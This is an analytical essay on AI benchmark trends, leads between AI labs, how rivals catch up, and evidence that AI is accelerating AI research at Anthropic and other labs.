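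GPT-4 may have been a bigger jump than o1, but the main series doesn't show it because the series starts with GPT-4. Later versions of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, score between 113 and 118 on the same index, so GPT-4 was roughly 8 to 13 points better. At 8 points a year, that is 12 to 20 months of progress, minus the time since the previous record. The frontier barely moved for the next year, and Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points in February 2024. The steady climb that gradualists can point to therefore comes mostly after that.

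Following a single company's products can also make progress look more sudden than it was. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 just over five months later. Someone who used only the models with "GPT" in their names would have seen almost eleven months of progress arrive at once. But OpenAI had released o3 and o3-pro in between, and GPT-5 beat o3-pro by only 2.5 points.

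### Tests that moved abruptly

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose sixtyfold, but general capability improved at its usual pace. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.0, and Opus 5, which Anthropic released five and a half months later, has 161.6. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so a gain of that size usually takes a little under six months.

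A test with a steep S-shaped curve, of the kind that Epoch AI fits to each benchmark, can behave this way. The two Claude scores are consistent with a curve that has a steepness of about 0.67 and reaches 50% at an ECI of about 163. On that curve, equal steps in capability have very unequal effects:

| ECI | Expected score on the test |
|---|---|
| 155 | 0.5% |
| 159 | 6% |
| 163 | 50% |
| 167 | 94% |
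| 171 | 99.5% |

Each row is about three and a half months of progress at the current rate. Someone who looked at the first two rows might think the problem was still years from a solution, and someone who looked at the next two might think AI had made a sudden breakthrough.

Two scores are too few to determine a curve reliably, but this one gives a rough check on whether GPT-6 Astra leapt ahead. At Astra's ECI of 166, the curve predicts a score of about 88% on ARC-AGI-3, but Astra scored 62.7%. ECI usually has a margin of error of about three points, which would put the prediction anywhere from 50% to 98%. Astra's score is therefore no evidence of a leap beyond the general trend, even though it doubled the July record.

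A combined index moves less than a single test because it includes many tests of different difficulty. At any given time, some are nearly saturated, some are still too hard for every model, and scores are rising quickly on only the rest. The index also measures capability rather than percentages, so a rise of 30 percentage points on one test may add only a few points to the index.

Some abrupt rises have causes other than the shape of the curve. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 easily took first place on ARC-AGI-3, although its ECI was slightly lower than that of the already available Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 must have been unusually good at something the test measures. A combined index can hide such advances, and it is smooth partly because it averages across tests.

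Robot control is a more recent example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 improved much less on a coding test, from 56.3% to 69.9%, and came second to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business tasks. A customer who needed to control robots might reasonably have called this a leap, but there was less reason to switch for office work.

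AI models have improved on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test, but corrections to the test make it hard to tell by how much. When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The first score was for the original 50 problems, and the second was for a corrected set of 43. Epoch published the corrected set in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in a problem can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, so some of the rise may have come from the corrections.

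Comparisons on the corrected set look less dramatic. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% and Fable 5 at 88%. OpenAI's figures, reproduced by the software company Vellum, also give Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, about 88%. The set has so few problems that each is worth more than two percentage points, so Astra's ten-point lead is about four problems.

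Astra's advantage in mathematics also didn't extend to software engineering. Lee gives Astra an overall ECI of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It set a record of 170 on a mathematics-only version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, below Fable 5.1's 167.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the day of its release. The two runs used the same model with different harnesses, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and retries.

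Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which doesn't favour any developer. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time). ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other developers' models.

OpenAI used the higher score in its announcement and described the test as saturated. The announcement also quotes a comment calling Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 a big leap for frontier models. According to the comment, Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

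Context matters on this test because a model exploring an unfamiliar environment builds up a long record of what it has tried. When the record no longer fits in the context window, the harness has to shorten it or store part of it elsewhere. Vellum says that in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier work instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. If similar features were used on ARC-AGI-3, they could have preserved details that a summary would lose, such as a failed move that revealed a rule.

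Astra's 99.9% is almost 70 percentage points higher than the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 scored six weeks earlier, in July. More than half of that difference, about 37 points, came from the change of harness. Opus 5 was not tested with a harness designed for it, as Astra was, so these results don't show how well it would do with one.

The higher score, 99.9%, may be a better guide to what customers are buying if they get the same features with the model. But the Standard harness is better for estimating how far behind a rival is, because the rival can probably copy a better way of keeping notes much faster than it can train a better model.

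Changing the tests can have a similar effect to changing the harness, and this is how Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. When Astra came out, it scored 61 and Fable 5.1 scored 66, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Four days later, Artificial Analysis removed a saturated science test and added new ones, and the gap shrank to two points. Three days after that, it added two more tests and the models tied at 53, though neither model had changed.

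Even on a single test, one measure can change a lot while another changes little. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose by only four percentage points. A model could get such a result by learning to decline to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong, without learning many new facts. That would help users who can't check the answers much more than users who can.

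### Emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about metrics a few years earlier, over what happens as language models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at that size.

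Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all five digits of a number right is

$$p^5$$

As $p$ rises from 50% to 70% and then 90%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% and then 59%. The model has improved by the same amount each time, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes the second improvement look much bigger. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on the arithmetic problems, GPT-3's progress looked much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared with just two metrics, neither of which gives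 partial credit. They could also produce apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

Later work still found some evidence of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with metrics that give partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that briefly training weaker models on a task brings out the ability earlier. In some cases, this let the researchers predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

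Models often improve more smoothly than their scores on strict metrics do, but those scores may still be the ones that matter. A company that needs correct invoices gains little from an AI that gets four digits out of five right. This supports Gwern's objection to Christiano that someone can predict a score correctly without knowing when the model will become useful.

These studies can't show how suddenly abilities will arrive in practice, because they compare models by size, not by release date. If a lab increases the size of its models gradually, even a sharp threshold may take several releases to cross. If it makes one very large increase, customers may see several abilities appear at once.

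### No step past human researchers

No AI so far can do everything a human researcher does, so past progress can't show what happens after a lab builds one that can. Hong tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Nobody knows what ECI score a model would need to meet that standard, or whether AI research would require a much higher score than other work.

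Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected progress to look fairly steady up to this point, and it mostly has. The evidence counts more against the idea that every important advance in AI puts its discoverer years ahead, but neither of them relies on that idea. It is weaker evidence against a feedback loop that becomes strong only after AI has taken over most of the research.

A change in the rate of progress could also make forecasts badly wrong, even without a jump. If models had kept to the 6-point trend of models without reasoning, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 145. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 20 points more, even though most releases in between improved only slightly on the one before. If full automation of research made progress several times faster again, forecasts that extend the trend in today's scores would also be too low.

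The index isn't precise enough to detect a small leap. For early December 2026, the upper end of Epoch's interval is about six points above its central forecast, which is over five months of progress. A lab could pull ahead by that much without clearly breaking the trend, and a lead of even a few months is large compared with the current gaps between the best models.

The dates also show only when labs released their models, not when they built them. A lab could make a sudden advance internally and release it in stages, or wait until a competitor had nearly caught up. In either case the public record would look smooth, even though the lab had a much better model than anyone else for several months.

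## How far ahead the leading lab is and how rivals catch up

GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top.

Epoch treats any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so a stricter rule would give somewhat longer leads. Small revisions to the index can also change who was ahead. In the edition used for this count, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in June 2026, but in the September edition, Fable 5 had passed it.

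### Leading for months by a few points

A lab's new model can also take the top place from one of its own, as OpenAI's o1 did from o1-mini. If we count successive top models from the same company as one lead, some leads become much longer.

| Company | Models in the lead | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 to March 2025 | 194 |
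| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November to December 2025 | 23 |

OpenAI led for seven months in 2025, but never by much. When it released GPT-5 in August, the best rival model was xAI's Grok 4, 2.9 points behind. GPT-5 Pro widened the gap to 3.4 points in October, or about three months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Google took first place the next month.

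A customer who always used the top model would have switched 17 times in 28 months, often for a gain of only a point or two. In spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, corporate IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model, and several Wall Street banks were focusing on offering their employees more than one.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If the leading labs stopped selling their best models, how far open-weight models lagged behind would determine how long everyone else waited for something comparable. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one.

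Those two figures seem inconsistent, because 8 points is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. One reason is that Epoch uses a lenient test of catching up. It re-estimates every score many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these estimates. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's raises the average lag from four months to six.

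The other reason is that the frontier moves in steps. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.4. GPT-5 Pro held the record, 150.5, until 18 November 2025, so Kimi was five months behind under the stricter test. The best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.5 points ahead of Kimi. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 9.9 points, equal to eight and a half months of progress at the usual pace. Kimi's lag in time grew by only three days, because it still matched the frontier of the previous November. Someone choosing a model that week would have cared more about the 9.9-point gap than the five-month lag.

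Chinese models have been an average of about seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is largely the same group. The average is higher partly because Epoch used a stricter test, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. It also covers a longer period, including the 14 months before any Chinese model beat GPT-4.

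All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also estimates how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. By the first measure, Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K3, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it came out in July 2026, based on a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. But if current trends continue, Chinese models will not match Claude Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it for selected partners in April 2026. This second lag is longer because the leaders are improving faster in these data, so the gap is widening.

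How far behind a model appears depends on which tests are used. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. Its developer, Moonshot, chose and ran 35 tests, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, an American model released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of them. But on FrontierMath it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

### Hacking tests

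In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in computer hacking. A year earlier, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

On 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

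V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. It did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far behind V4-Pro is, although AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

A low price may keep a model in use even when it is months behind. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at listed prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

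### Why the real lag may be longer

Scores on public tests rise faster than general ability when developers train their models on similar problems or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. *How far behind are open models?* checks for this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. This lag is 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

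The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in a single model. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from a well-known public coding test and a private one that has a model rewrite a program in another language.

| Coding test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
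|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 42% | 61% | 78% |

GLM-5.2 scores close to GPT-5.5 on the public test but far below it on the private one, where CAISI also found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Some of this difference may be because PortBench is harder and so separates strong models better. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

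Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could inflate its scores. Even so, the true lag for general work is probably closer to the lag measured by private tests, because customers' own problems are private too and closed labs learn from more business customers.

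It is less clear whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, says it narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. But *How far behind are open models?* reports that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since.

### How followers catch up

If a lab has about as many chips as the leader, it can repeat the leader's work once it knows what to try. This is probably the main reason the biggest American labs stay so close together.

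Followers with fewer chips can also catch up, because reaching a given level of capability takes less compute over time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.7 on the ECI in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5's 150 eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations for V4-Pro and nearly seven times as many, about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and if V4-Pro's public test scores are inflated, the real reduction in compute is smaller.

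Knowledge of what to try spreads through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Meta's recovery may be an example. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored almost ten points below o1, which was already over three months old. Meta then set up a new AI lab and hired researchers from its competitors. A year later its Muse Spark was only 3.3 points behind the best public model. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the people it hired.

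Another method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Either way, it gets examples of good work for less than it would pay experts to produce them.

scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese labs, but nobody outside those labs knows how much they gained. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about autumn 2025, which is consistent with distillation. It is also what you would expect if following is simply easier than leading, or if the Chinese labs concentrated on the skills that the index tests.

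A model distilled from the leader's model may be weak wherever the leader's model refuses to answer. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If the American models had blocked most requests for such work, Moonshot would have had few examples to copy.

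Sometimes a follower needs only to believe that something can be done. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI says it decided to try all the open ones because of those rumours and a "step change" in an internal model. Its AI agents had a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first of them were launched. The rumours were at least partly wrong, since the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had solved a problem about the related Euler equations, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

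### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Its ECI score was almost nine months ahead of the older trend. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 passed several of the scores that o1-preview was first to reach, so the lag on those tests was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

A month before R1, DeepSeek had looked much further behind. Its V3 model, from December 2024, scored 9.7 points below the full version of o1, or about eight months of progress at the current rate. But V3 was a good model that lacked one important method, reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. Adding this took DeepSeek far less computation than training a new model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that an updated R1 from May 2025 took about $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations in total, compared with $3.3 \times 10^{24}$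 for V3, so the extra training added roughly a fifth to V3's total.

OpenAI hid o1-preview's full reasoning from users, which made the model harder to copy, but rivals could still see that the method worked. DeepSeek may have begun its own research on reasoning before September 2024, in which case the work took longer than the 4.3 months between the two releases.

DeepSeek was also still behind OpenAI after R1, since OpenAI had released the full o1 in December. The updated R1 came within a point of o1 more than five months after o1's release, and by then OpenAI had o3, which scored about five points higher. DeepSeek had turned a breakthrough into a method anyone could use, but OpenAI kept its lead by improving its models further.

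DeepSeek caught up quickly because the method it lacked was cheap to apply and it already had a suitable model. A follower would need longer if the next advance depended on a training run that only the leader could afford.

### What could make a lead last

Computing power is the hardest advantage to copy. It limits both how large a model a lab can train and how many copies the lab can run afterwards. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the work took 88 hours. If chips were the only constraint, a rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips would need about 37 days. The gap in computing power could grow if a better model also brings in money for more chips.

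Secrecy works best for methods that nobody can infer from the finished product. It would not have stopped DeepSeek from trying long reasoning, but it could hide how a lab prepares its data or keeps a very large training run stable. Such details can take a follower months to work out, but departing employees know them.

A lab can slow distillation by restricting who may use its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Its rivals then can't collect the model's answers or use it in their own research. But the lab loses revenue, and competitors with a similar model may sell theirs first. AISI cautions that the 4-to-7-month lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large advances in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

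Keeping a model entirely inside the company gives the most protection and prevents outsiders from measuring the lead. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch and 15 weeks before the public could use Claude Fable 5, a model of similar strength. Mythos Preview's ECI score is about 161 by scaling01's estimate, compared with about 156 for the best public model in late February, so Anthropic may have been using a model more than four months ahead of anything its customers could buy. This lead is a rough estimate because the score could be several points off and the February version may have been weaker than the launched one.

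### The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* says the company used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Astra only translated the finished proof into Lean and verified it, which took another 17 hours.

The proof is probably correct. It shows that the equations can break down, with a fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point after a finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check has given mathematicians confidence in the result. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed by 22 September that the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from it.

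Whether OpenAI has solved the prize problem is a separate question. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement describes the right problem. OpenAI's proof applies an outside force to the fluid, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats it as an open question whether such a result satisfies the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem. The official problem description does allow a proof of breakdown to use a force if the force is smooth and meets certain other conditions. The institute had not accepted the proof when International Business Times reported on it in September, and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

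Even a fully accepted proof would be an imprecise measure of OpenAI's lead. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) on this problem, so the result reflects heavy computing as well as a better model. Unless Astra is run with the same resources, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The proof is still good evidence that within days of releasing its best public model, OpenAI had something stronger. Astra's two-point lead over its nearest Anthropic rival therefore understates what OpenAI could do that month. But it may not understate OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, which also uses models before releasing them. The real gap between the labs matches the public one if both are about four months ahead of their own products, but it could be several times as large if only one is.

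## How soon a leading lab could get there

Outsiders normally see a lab's models only after release. In 2026 Anthropic made an exception for METR, whose staff spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR published its report on 5 November, and that month some prominent forecasters began to expect that AI would be able to take over AI research during 2027.

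### What METR measured

METR's main evidence is how fast Anthropic's models have climbed on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AECI includes some internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the central result. Since October 2025 the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. (The "RSI" in his title is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

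This speed-up comes on top of the one that reasoning models brought, since METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the first year of those models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found the earlier speed-up on three of four measures.

The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimate, in the system card for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

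The estimated speedup also depends on when the faster period is assumed to have started. Anthropic published an earlier version of this calculation when it launched Mythos Preview in April 2026. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9, if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of more than four, if it changed with the next Opus model. Both results relied heavily on Mythos Preview, which was 5.8 points above the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above it. METR had several more models, so one exceptional release affects its estimate less.

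Part of the acceleration may be Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's public index rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. Over the same periods, the best score from any lab rose by about 15 points a year and then by about 18, which is only a fifth faster. Each rate comes from just two scores, and each score could be off by about three points. But METR also lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as one reason its estimate could be too high.

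### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

This doesn't mean that AI makes Anthropic's research twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be 1.2. The research speed-up is then

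$$\frac{2}{2-0.8\times(2-1)}\approx 1.7$$

The same calculation gives about 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.1 if it is three times as fast. All these figures are slightly too low because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

This helps reconcile METR's report with Anthropic's earlier, more modest claims. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Both claims are compatible with a research speed-up of 1.7 times. But METR reviewed the August report separately and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown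 calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an increase in one person's productivity doesn't directly translate into the same increase for the whole company.

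An earlier estimate of fourfold productivity had the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests comparing the gain from AI with a speedup of the employees themselves. If the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as well off giving up AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thinks the gain was very unlikely to be that large.

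In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median technical worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two figures can differ because people can use AI to quickly finish tasks they wouldn't have thought worth doing by hand. The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small survey with poorly designed questions. METR's November conclusion therefore rests mainly on the test scores and on internal evidence that the public can't see.

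The redactions are the report's biggest weakness. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

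METR's list of limitations, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also includes reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. But the estimate could also be too high, because AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast.

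### From helping to leading

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind these figures.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it can't explain a doubling by itself. Suppose Claude did its share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed. Research would then be

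$$\frac{1}{0.74}\approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Most of a larger gain would have to come from Claude helping with work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

The dates projected from this index depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share started at 1% and keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 50% around February 2027 and 90% at the end of that year. On an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates the data and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the last part of the work may be much harder to hand over than the first quarter of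 it was.

In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

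According to The Random Archivist's *2027*, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement in November. In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety rules, "High" meant that a model helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", required AI that could fully automate AI research, or sustained progress at about five times the 2024 pace. A model could therefore be rated "High" even if it sped up research by far less than that.

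The speed-up probably differs between labs. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering most at Anthropic, somewhat less at OpenAI and much less at Google DeepMind. Google may be catching up. In October its co-founder Sergey Brin said it was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors he expected faster improvement over the next 12 months.

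### Is the loop sustaining itself?

A doubled pace doesn't show that AI research now accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that self-acceleration would require each ECI point to raise research productivity by 15%, and that the figure for Anthropic's models was at most 9%. Their data end with Claude Opus 4.8, before METR's report.

METR's figures allow an update. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points. If Anthropic's index is rising by about 29 points a year, roughly twice its old rate, it gains five points in two months, so staff productivity would have to double about every two months. Even in the Slack polls, which probably exaggerate, productivity took longer than that to double. This is only a rough check because the two indexes use different scales, but it suggests that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself in October. Anthropic would have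 to keep adding chips and researchers to maintain the pace.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that the test scores reflect real work at all. In September, before METR's report, he argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google through October. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. He thinks real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks with a clear right answer.

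Naam's evidence seriously challenges forecasts that extend benchmark trends, but it doesn't directly contradict METR, whose claim covers only well-specified tasks. Naam also used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released any with enough detail. AI may be improving twice as fast at tasks that a computer can check and much more slowly at everything else. If so, how soon it could take over AI research depends on how much of that research a computer can check.

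### What the forecasters expect

Forecasts for AGI or something close to it range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Zvi reports the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Metaculus, a forecasting website, listed its median forecasts in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, for its June 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

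| Source | What would arrive | When | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 | No major deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No major deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | A company target |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Median |
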